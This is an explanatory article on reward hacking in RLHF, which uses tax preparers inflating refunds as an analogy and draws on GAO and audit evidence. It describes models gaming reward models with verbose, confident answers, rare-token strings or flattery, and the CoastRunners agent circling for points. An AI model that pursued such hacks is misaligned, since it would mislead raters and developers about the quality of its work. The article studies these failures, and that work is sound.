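# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why gamed metrics such as refund size fail as proxies for quality work

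## The refund metric and how human feedback trains a model

Reward hacking means raising a score in ways that fail to serve, or even harm, the goal the score stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Reward hacking has become a practical concern with language models because developers train many of them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward is a prediction of how highly people would rate an answer, which may not match how good the answer is.

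The true goal is what the person who sets the task wants, such as a correct and useful answer. The proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. Tax preparation is a convenient first example because the proxy, the refund, is a sum of money and the law determines the right answer.

### A preparer judged by refund size

Suppose a client pays someone to prepare her tax return and judges the work only by the size of the refund. The figures here are invented. The law entitles her to a refund of $3,000 based on her real income and expenses. If the preparer claims more, she owes the excess back, plus a penalty of one fifth of the excess if the tax authority checks the return.

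| Refund claimed (dollars) | Error in the return | What she has after a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1,200 too low | 1,800 |
| 2,400 | 600 too low | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | none | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 too high | 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 too high | 2,600 |

Up to the correct figure of 3,000 dollars, the size of the refund is a fair guide to the quality of the work. A preparer who raises the refund from 1,800 to 3,000 dollars has found deductions that a careless colleague missed, and the client keeps the difference. The client owes any amount above 3,000 dollars back to the tax authority and may also face a penalty. The refund increases with each row of the table, but the quality of the return peaks at 3,000 dollars and then falls.

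The client cannot tell from the size of the refund whether the return is correct. A refund of 4,000 dollars that is wrong for her might be exactly right for her neighbour. To catch the error, she would have to know her own correct figure, which is what she hired the preparer to work out. She may not learn from experience either, because the check can come years later or never. If nobody checks a false return, she ends up richer and pleased with the service, even though the goal was a correct return. The figures here are invented, so they cannot show how often real preparers inflate refunds. That would take field data.

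### From comparisons to a score

RLHF began with simple simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests, using a procedure that became standard. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that follows instructions.

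First, hired labellers write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in the training set for InstructGPT), and the developers train the model to imitate them. In the human feedback stage that follows, people compare outputs. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and gathered 64,832 such judgements. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

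*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, which is why raters are asked for comparisons. In an example it gives from a public dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater picked the second answer. Such a choice doesn't record the rater's reason, which here might have been the name, the caution, the length or the polite tone.

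The developers next fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

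If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a rater picks the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. This is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer one point lower.

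Only the difference between two answers' scores affects which one people are predicted to prefer. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and no point on the scale marks an answer as correct. In the tax case, the law at least provided a correct figure of 3,000 dollars.

Labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. Much of the models' error therefore probably reflects disagreement among people rather than bad fitting. But this test measures only how well the models predict raters' choices, not whether raters pick the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge two ways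 in which the ratings differ from the goal. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. They also put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, whereas in the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

### Training against the score

The model that answers users is called the policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability. The last step of RLHF changes those probabilities so as to make the following quantity as large as possible:

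$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over prompts $x$ and then over the answers $y$ that the policy gives to them. The term $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was after imitation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

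The training program draws a prompt, samples an answer from the policy, looks up its score, subtracts the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and adjusts the policy to make better-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm for this adjustment is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. InstructGPT's training also rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had worsened its results on some public benchmarks.

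Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the data gives its scores some support. The second effect guards against reward hacking.

If the policy could take any shape at all, calculus would give the best one directly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

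Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. If two answers begin equally likely and score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. The one-point lead may be only a small error in the reward model, but when the penalty for moving away from the old probabilities is weak (a low $\beta$), the trained model will almost always produce the higher-scoring answer rather than the other. Optimisation pressure is the general term for how strongly a procedure selects or trains for a high score.

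The proxy still has value. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. As with the missed deductions in the tax case, both the score and the work improved.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise that needs no training. It draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of this procedure from the starting model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Strictly, this is an upper bound, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes from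 a proof by Beirami and colleagues. The divergence grows slowly because every answer is still one that the original model could have given.

Slow growth does not protect against a rare bad answer with a very high score. If such an answer turns up once in a thousand draws and outscores everything else, best-of-10 returns it about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

Even ordinary errors make the highest of several scores likely to be too high. If ten honest preparers work separately on the same return, and each is as likely to land above the correct refund as below it, the chance that all ten land below is 1 in 1,024. A client who files the largest of the ten drafts will therefore almost certainly overclaim, although nobody cheated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to best-of-n.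 *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests on models that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as n grew.

### How the two cases correspond

| Tax return | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Client | Human rater |
| Size of the refund | Reward model's score |
| Correct return | Good answer |
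| Preparer | Policy |

The KL penalty also has a rough counterpart, an office rule that new returns must stay close to the way the office has always prepared them.

The comparison is inexact in places. The client looks at one number, whereas a rater reads the whole answer and can catch some of its faults. But RLHF has two proxies, because ratings stand in for quality and the reward model's score stands in for ratings. A policy can therefore score well with answers that raters like but that aren't good, or with answers that no rater would like but that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of each: verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful, and strings of rare tokens (fragments of words) that happen to raise the score. More careful raters would help with the first kind but do little about the second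 unless the new ratings covered such strings.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had seen the same problem in central banking. In the early 1970s several central banks, including the Bank of England, began to use the money supply to guide policy. Each chose the measure of money that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed Britain's experience at a conference in Sydney that July, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published his revised paper in 1976. He remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

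A first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It says it was striking in 1975 that the breakdowns were worst for the very measures the banks had picked as targets. It also describes two ways a target can spoil a measure: the people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to report success, may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Like those authorities, the client with the large refund has little reason to ask how it came about.

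Later writers turned the remark into a general rule. Hoskin wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the now familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The slogan is too blunt a description of RLHF. The refund stays a useful measure up to 3,000 dollars, and InstructGPT improved when it was trained towards its target. Goodhart's own wording fits better because it mentions pressure, and the damage depends on how hard someone optimises the measure. Researchers call the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true goal gets worse "overoptimisation". Gao and colleagues ran experiments in which a fixed reward model stood in for the true goal, and they measured its score rising and then falling.

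### Hacking, honest error and lack of skill

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of reward hacking: it occurs when optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while they degrade the true objective. A bad answer with a high score is therefore not always reward hacking, because the shift must be systematic. Stricter mathematical definitions exist, but this one is enough to distinguish reward hacking from related problems.

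A preparer who misreads a form makes an honest error. Such errors fall on both sides of the correct figure, and pressure for large refunds does not by itself make one preparer's errors more frequent. But honest errors can still lead to reward hacking, as the ten drafts show. Each draft contained only an honest error, and the client's habit of filing the one with the largest refund consistently biased the result upwards. The hacking lies in the client's selection and cannot be found in any one preparer's work.

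Reward hacking also differs from lack of skill. A preparer who does not know the deductions produces a low refund and a poor return, and training can improve both together. With hacking, the proxy is high even though the work is poor. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The agent was skilled enough to time its circles to the return of the targets, but it used that skill to raise its score instead of finishing the race.

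Overfitting, a common fault in machine learning, is also different from overoptimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. Lambert argues that an overoptimised model has become better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score was never quite the right measure. Testing the model on new prompts with the same reward model would therefore miss the problem.

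It can be hard to tell from a single output whether a model is being clumsy or repeating a habit that raters rewarded. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and either explanation might be right. Finding out would require comparing models optimised more and less strongly to see whether the hedging increases with the score.

A model can learn to hack its reward without knowing what a rater is or aiming to deceive one, because training reinforces whatever scored well. The reward is a number that doesn't record why an answer earned it. If a true answer and a confident false one start out equally likely and both score 2, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Some models may come to represent the evaluator as something to outwit, and Wang and colleagues think that this happens and makes the problem worse, but the training objective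 doesn't require it. Tax offices could similarly drift toward larger refunds without a single dishonest employee. If clients go where refunds are largest, the offices that happen to read the rules generously will grow and the strict ones will lose business.

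## Field evidence: tax preparers and the size of refunds

The client in the invented example could not tell a good return from a false one by looking at the refund. In early 2014, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent staff posing as taxpayers to 19 randomly chosen offices of commercial preparers in one metropolitan area. GAO had made up the taxpayers' circumstances and worked out their returns with advice from Congress's own tax experts, so it knew the correct refund for each visit. McTigue (2014) described the results to the Senate Finance Committee in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*.

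### The undercover visits

In ten visits the investigator played a waitress, a single mother with cash tips her employer did not know about. She had two children, but only one lived with her. Her correct refund was $3,804. In the other nine visits the client was a married mechanic with three children at home and side income from repairs and babysitting that did not appear on any wage form. His correct refund was $2,351.

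| Client | Errors in the refund (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Waitress, 10 visits | −52, 1, 17, 654 (four times), 3,718 (three times) |
| Mechanic, 9 visits | 0, 45, 45, 100, 100, 2,677, 3,208, 3,248, 3,281 |

Two preparers got the refund right, one for each client. One refund was $52 too low, and the other 16 were too high. GAO counted the waitress's $1 error as correct because it came from rounding. The text version of GAO's chart labels the return with a $0 error as the waitress's, but that would give her eleven returns from ten visits, so it must be the mechanic's.

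Several preparers made the same mistakes on the waitress's return. Four left out her cash tips, which added $654 to the refund. Three left out the tips and also claimed the child who lived elsewhere for the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers that is larger for those with more qualifying children. The two mistakes together added $3,718.

Some of the preparers seem not to have known the rules. One heard that the waitress's older child stayed with her at weekends, consulted the office manager, and wrongly told the waitress that she could claim the child if nobody else did. Five of the seven preparers who deducted sales tax for the mechanic claimed less than they could have, which a preparer seeking the largest refund would not do.

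In two of the mechanic's visits, the preparer calculated the refund with and without the side income, showed the client both results, and then left the income out. These preparers had the skill and information to produce a more accurate return, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. McTigue does not give their reasons. They may have wanted to please the client, expected nobody to check, or had some other motive.

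GAO's scripts are probably part of the reason the errors tended to raise refunds. Both clients had income that no employer had reported, and leaving it out raised the refund. A script with more deductions to overlook might have produced more refunds that were too low. In a similar GAO exercise eight years earlier, also with 19 visits, some errors raised refunds and others lowered them. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) lists five visits in which the preparer's work produced unwarranted extra refunds, the largest almost $2,000, and two in which it cost the taxpayer more than $1,500. In seven of the nine visits where itemising deductions mattered, preparers failed to itemise or missed some deductions.

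### Choosing the largest refund

Suppose the waitress had taken her papers to several of the ten preparers and filed the return with the largest refund. This would be best-of-n sampling, with the preparers' returns in place of a model's answers, and we can calculate the result from the ten errors GAO recorded.

With two preparers there are 45 possible pairs. Seven of the ten returns did not have the $3,718 error, and 21 pairs consist only of those seven. The other 24 pairs include at least one return with the $3,718 error, and she would file that one. Among the 21 remaining pairs, three consist only of the nearly correct returns (−52, 1 and 17), which leaves 18 pairs where the largest error is $654. In the last three pairs the largest error is $17 twice and $1 once. Her average overstatement is therefore

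$$\frac{24\times 3{,}718 + 18\times 654 + 2\times 17 + 1\times 1}{45} = \frac{101{,}039}{45} \approx 2{,}245 \text{ dollars.}$$

The same counting gives the other rows of this table. The columns for $3,718, $654, $17 and $1 each give the number of sets in which that amount is the largest error.

| Preparers compared | Possible sets | $3,718 | $654 | $17 | $1 | Average overstatement | Chance of filing the correct return |
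|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $1,374 | 10% |
| 2 | 45 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 1 | $2,245 | 2% |
| 3 | 120 | 85 | 34 | 1 | 0 | $2,819 | 0% |
| 5 | 252 | 231 | 21 | 0 | 0 | $3,463 | 0% |

(In the first row, the tenth set is the single return that was $52 too low.)

The preparers do the same work in every row, and only the number of returns the client compares changes. With one preparer, she has a 30% chance of filing a return that overstates her refund by $3,718. The chance rises to 92% with five. With three or more preparers, she can never file the correct return, because at least one of the others will always show a larger refund. The mechanic would reject his one correct return with only two preparers, because it had the smallest refund of the nine. His average overstatement would rise from $1,412 with one preparer to $2,290 with two.

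Unlike the ten honest drafts described earlier, the waitress's returns overstate her refund by an average of $1,374 even before she compares them. Choosing the return with the largest refund adds to that overstatement.

These dollar amounts rest on ten returns, three of which share the same pair of mistakes, and another ten offices would give different amounts. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the largest of several refunds can never be below their average. Whether a larger refund is also a worse one depends on whether the errors raise or lower refunds. In the 2006 visits where bad preparation cost the taxpayer more than $1,500, a client who compared refunds might well have gotten a better return.

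Fees limit how many preparers a real client would try. The ten preparers charged the waitress $289 on average. A second preparer would add about $870 to her expected refund, a fourth about $390 and a fifth about $255. If she had to pay each of them, she would stop at four even if she cared only about money in hand, because the fifth would add less than the average fee. Sampling another response from a language model costs far less than hiring another preparer.

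### Evidence from audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns in detail to learn how well people comply with tax law. McTigue used these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2009 to estimate that 60% of returns from paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax due or the refund, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves. The median extra tax owed was $354 on returns from paid preparers and $169 on self-prepared returns.

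People with complicated affairs use preparers more often, so some of this difference would exist even if preparers had no effect. Preparers also depend on what clients tell them, and clients may leave something out. GAO pointed to both problems but could not measure how much of the gap they explain.

GAO also estimated that the median refund was 36% higher for people who used a preparer, at $4,277 against $3,143. These overall figures look wrong, because both are higher than the median in every income group that GAO lists, and a population's median cannot exceed the medians of all its parts. The figures for separate income groups are a safer guide, and in these, preparers' clients had median refunds 14% to 42% higher than those of people who filed for themselves.

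Larger refunds could come from good work. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Why do low income families use tax preparers*, an earlier study found that low-income workers who already knew about the EITC were more likely to receive it if they used a paid preparer.

*Seeking Professional Advice* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 1989 study by Klepper and Nagin, which used audits from 1982 to compare items with clear reporting rules to items on which official rulings varied. Preparers made clients more compliant on the clear items and tended to make them less compliant on the ambiguous ones. The size of a refund is therefore more likely to mislead a client about the quality of the work where the law is vague. However, the audits measured compliance by the IRS's own standard, and on an ambiguous item the preparer's reading may be as defensible as the auditor's.

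To estimate how preparers affect tax returns, researchers have to separate that effect from differences in the kind of client preparers attract. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking Professional Help*, tried to do this with about 135,000 random audits from 2006 to 2014. People are more likely to hire a preparer where many of their neighbours do, so, according to the study's 2019 draft, the researchers used the share of taxpayers with a preparer in each postal district to predict whether a given person would hire one. If that share affects a person's honesty only through whether the person hires a preparer, then comparing districts can show the preparer's effect. The published estimate is that preparers increase the income left off a return by roughly $3,900.

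The assumption about neighbours could fail if, for example, they swap advice on what to leave off a return as well as the names of preparers. In the draft, which used fewer years of audits, the main estimate was $3,106, and other ways of predicting who hires a preparer gave estimates between $1,301 and $5,594. DeBacker and colleagues also compared tax as a share of total income before and after audit. The share that preparers' clients first reported was a little over one percentage point lower than other people's, but the difference disappeared after the auditors' corrections. On this estimate, the auditors disallowed nearly all of the saving, though some of it will have come from arithmetic slips and good-faith mistakes.

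DeBacker and colleagues found no similar effect for volunteers who prepare low-income people's returns for free. The volunteers' clients complied about as well as people who filed for themselves. This fits the idea that competition for paying clients pushes preparers towards larger refunds. But volunteers also see simpler returns and may be more cautious, so pay is only one possible reason for the difference.

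The evidence that preparers lead clients to report too little is fairly good for recent decades, but it depends on how each study accounts for taxpayers' choice of preparer. *Tax Return Preparers and Tax Evasion*, an older study by Dubin, Kalsow and Udell, found that the people who sought out practitioners had more opportunity to evade tax, and that practitioners then reduced their evasion below what it would otherwise have been. Analyses of the random audits also conflict on whether errors are more common on paid returns. GAO found mistakes in business income on 77% of paid returns and 73% of self-prepared ones, whereas the 2019 draft gives 81% and 88% for income from sole proprietorships. Both found larger amounts of money at stake on the paid returns.

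### Clients who change preparers

If some preparers consistently produce lower tax bills than others, a client's bill should change when she switches between them. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*, tracked these switches in US tax returns from 2011 to 2020.

They first needed a measure of how much tax a return saves. For each return they worked out the tax that would be due if all the person's income were ordinary wages with no deductions or credits, subtracted the tax actually paid, and divided by income. Someone with an income of $100,000, a calculated tax of $17,000 and a final tax of $9,000 would have a saving of 8 percentage points. They then split the saving $z_{it}$ of taxpayer $i$ in year $t$ into parts:

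$$z_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_{J(i,t)} + x_{it}'\beta + r_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ captures the taxpayer's fixed characteristics, $\psi_{J(i,t)}$ is the effect of the preparer she used that year, $x_{it}$ covers her income, her state and the year, and $r_{it}$ is the residual. Because $\alpha_i$ doesn't change when she switches preparers, the change in her saving helps identify the difference between the two preparers' effects.

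A preparer one standard deviation better at saving tax lowers clients' tax by 0.5 percentage points of income, or $500 on an income of $100,000. Differences between taxpayers matter much more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Savings rose when clients moved to a preparer whose other clients saved more, and fell by a similar amount when they moved to one whose other clients saved less. Savings had been steady before the moves, and incomes did not change systematically around them, which makes it less likely that a change in the clients' own affairs caused both the move and the new tax bill.

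Avivi and colleagues measured tax savings from returns as clients filed them, so the savings may include false deductions as well as lawful ones. To look for evasion, they also estimated each preparer's effect on the chance that the IRS selects a client for audit. Clients of preparers who saved them an extra percentage point of tax had a chance of audit 0.2 percentage points higher, a sizeable difference given that the IRS audits fewer than 1% of taxpayers in a year. But differences in tax savings explain only about 2% of the variation in audit risk between preparers, so many preparers who save their clients a lot have clients with no unusual audit risk.

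Selection for audit shows only that the IRS suspects a problem, although 85% of these audits end in a correction. The link also doesn't show that preparers cause evasion, since clients who want to evade tax may seek out preparers known for low tax bills. The study excludes people who earn less than the standard deduction. For everyone else, it suggests that clients who choose preparers by how much tax they save will, on average, pick ones the IRS suspects slightly more often.

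### How preparers are paid

None of the 19 preparers in GAO's visits is known to have charged a percentage of the refund, which would have given them an obvious reason to inflate it. Their fees ran from $160 to $408 for the waitress and from $300 to $587 for the mechanic, and the two who got the refund right charged $260 and $311, within those ranges. Preparers said their prices depended on the time of year, the time of day and the forms involved, and that the EITC form was the most expensive to file. A preparer who charged by the form could therefore earn more by claiming the credit, and leaving out the mechanic's side income made him look eligible for it.

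Avivi and colleagues had fee data for about a fifth of taxpayers, mostly people with higher incomes. Preparers who saved clients more tax charged higher fees. But among the clients of any one preparer, a 1% larger saving was associated with a fee only 0.006% higher, after adjusting for the return's complexity. This looks more like preparers charging higher prices because of a record of low tax bills than taking a commission on each return.

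*Tax Preparers, Refund Anticipation Products, and EITC Noncompliance* (Jones, 2017) comes closest to testing the incentive itself. Many preparers used to offer loans against a client's expected refund. In 2010 the IRS stopped telling them whether a client had debts that would reduce the refund, and one large lender had to leave the market, so most of these loans disappeared. Preparers switched to selling temporary bank accounts that receive the refund and pay the preparation fee out of it. They could add further charges, which tended to be higher on returns with more credits and larger refunds.

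Jones matched tax records to household surveys to estimate who was entitled to the EITC. In the tax year of the change, wrongful payments became more frequent and larger among people who used a preparer and bought one of these products. Because the timing of the change came from outside the industry, this is better evidence on incentives than a comparison of high-fee and low-fee preparers. It still relies on survey answers, rather than audits, to determine where children live, and the people who bought the new accounts may have differed from those who had taken the loans.

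The US Treasury's conduct rules for tax professionals, known as Circular 230, bar accountants, lawyers and other practitioners from charging contingent fees, such as a share of the refund, for preparing returns, with a few exceptions. In *Ridgely v. Lew* (2014), a federal court in Washington ruled that the IRS could not apply the ban to ordinary refund claims, which an accountant files after the original return but before any audit. In December 2024 the Treasury proposed to withdraw the ban as a separate rule and instead treat contingent fees for preparing returns or refund claims as misconduct. Circular 230 generally does not cover preparers without professional credentials, who do much of the paid tax preparation.

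### Oversight and warning letters

The IRS tried in 2011 to require testing and training for all paid preparers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it had no authority to do so, and Congress has not given it that authority since. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 575,000 of the 870,000 registered preparers, or 66%, had no professional credentials, up from 55% in 2014. Bills to let the Treasury regulate preparers were then pending in Congress. The IRS had planned a single strategy for dealing with bad preparers, but in June 2025 it told GAO that it could not carry it out during staff cuts and a reorganisation.

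Penalties apply to every paid preparer. A preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position faces a fine of $1,000 or half of what they earned from preparing the return, whichever is greater, and can be imprisoned for three years for wilful fraud. These penalties deter preparers only if the IRS finds the false returns.

The IRS has tested a cheaper approach, which is to send a letter before the filing season to preparers whose previous returns had probably contained errors. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers* reports a randomised trial that began in December 2020. Of 4,445 preparers whom the IRS had not contacted in the previous three years, 3,555 received a letter. Among the 890 who did not, 31.9% of returns had likely errors. The letter reduced this share by 2.1 percentage points and reduced total refunds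 per preparer by about $36,000, from $395,000. A version redesigned using behavioural science worked no better than the old letter.

The letter had no detectable effect on another 2,725 preparers whom the IRS had already contacted in recent years. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests that warnings may become less effective when repeated. These preparers may also have already made the easy corrections, or they may be the ones who don't respond to letters.

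The trial also relied on proxies. Only an audit can establish a real error, so the researchers counted returns that matched common patterns of error. A preparer could lower that count by preparing returns more carefully or by learning which patterns attract attention. The researchers also treated the whole $129 million fall in refunds as money saved, although credits claimed with likely errors fell by only about $13,000 per preparer. The rest of the fall may include errors that the patterns missed, but it could also include lawful claims that nervous preparers left out, so a smaller refund is no better a sign of a correct return than a larger one.

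### Whose goal the return serves

GAO's visits cannot show how common inflated refunds are, because they covered only businesses with ten or more offices in one city, in a state that did not regulate preparers. The larger studies cover far more returns, but none of them observed clients comparing refunds and filing the largest. That step comes from the calculation with the waitress's returns, which shows what a client who did this would get but not how many do.

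Some clients may want an overstated refund. A preparer who leaves out the waitress's tips has failed her if she wants a lawful return, but has done what she asked if she wants as much money as possible and accepts the risk of a penalty. In the second case, the preparer hasn't gamed anything by her standard, even though the return is false by the tax authority's and the government loses money until someone checks. Clients probably differ in which they want. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Behavioral Factors in Tax Preparer and Tax Compliance Choices* (Alm, Yan and colleagues, 2026), many participants gave up substantial expected earnings rather than report too little income. Participants also preferred preparers with credentials, even when the credential made no difference to the result.

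With language models, too, whether a high rating counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal the rating was meant to represent. A user may enjoy a flattering answer that the developer regards as a failure, or want help with something that harms other people. Someone has to decide whose goal counts before measuring the gap between that goal and the rating.

Preparers also differ from models in how they come to produce a high score. A preparer can know that a claim is false, weigh the fee against the risk of prison, and refuse the client. Clients influence her slowly, by giving her business or taking it elsewhere. RLHF changes a model's probabilities directly and repeats the change over many answers, so the size of the effects among preparers is a poor guide to how fast a model would learn to game its reward. The comparison is closest for best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring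 answer without changing the model, much as clients can select preparers who promise large refunds without changing how any preparer works.

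## Theory: what a measure leaves out

The size of a refund does not show whether the facts on the return are true. When four preparers left out the waitress's tips, they made the return less accurate but raised the refund by $654. Economists studied this problem in ordinary workplaces long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. They call it a principal–agent problem, in which a principal sets rewards for an agent whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing a reward for an AI system as a closely related problem.

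### Workers with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that tests cover. Most earlier theory had treated effort as a single quantity, so stronger incentives increased it. In the paper's model, the worker has several tasks, so pay also affects how she divides her attention among them.

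In a simple version, the worker spends $t_1$ hours on a task the employer can measure and $t_2$ hours on one the employer cannot. The work is worth $B(t_1,t_2)$ to the employer and takes $C(t_1+t_2)$ in effort from the worker. This effort depends only on her total hours, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. Her pay is a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output.

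Two more assumptions matter. The first is that people will do some work for a fixed wage, because work is not unpleasant until there is too much of it. The second is that the whole job is worth nothing if the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task.

The best $\alpha$ is then zero. With a flat wage, the worker puts in her usual hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows the employer's instructions. If $\alpha$ is even slightly positive, an hour on the measured task earns more than an hour on the other, so she moves all her time to the measured task and the job becomes worthless. If $\alpha$ is negative, she drops the measured task and works fewer hours. This result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, although economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay.

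When the tasks compete less directly, some incentive pay is usually worthwhile. Leaving aside random error in the measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, which comes from the second derivatives of the worker's cost, is the amount of unmeasured effort she gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour is worth $40 on the measured task and $60 on the unmeasured one. If each extra measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best rate is 40 − 30, or $10 an hour. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the best rate is −$8, and the employer would do better to discourage measured output. If the tasks are complementary, so that each extra measured hour adds half an hour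 of unmeasured work, the best rate rises to $70.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found support for their theory in fast-food chains. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running very similar restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so strong rewards for today's sales are less likely to make her let the restaurant run down. Other theories could explain the same pattern. Prendergast (1999) surveyed research on incentives and reported that recent empirical work had illustrated the shift towards rewarded tasks more directly.

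### A preparer with ten hours

In this invented example, a preparer will work ten hours on a return for a flat fee and does not mind how she divides them. Each hour she spends looking for deductions adds $200 to the refund. Checking the client's facts, such as where the children live, adds nothing to it on average. The return needs both kinds of work, so let its value to the client be $100\sqrt{dc}$ dollars, where $d$ is the hours spent on deductions and $c$ the hours spent on checking.

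| Hours on deductions | Hours on checking | Added refund (dollars) | Value of the return (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 8 | 2 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

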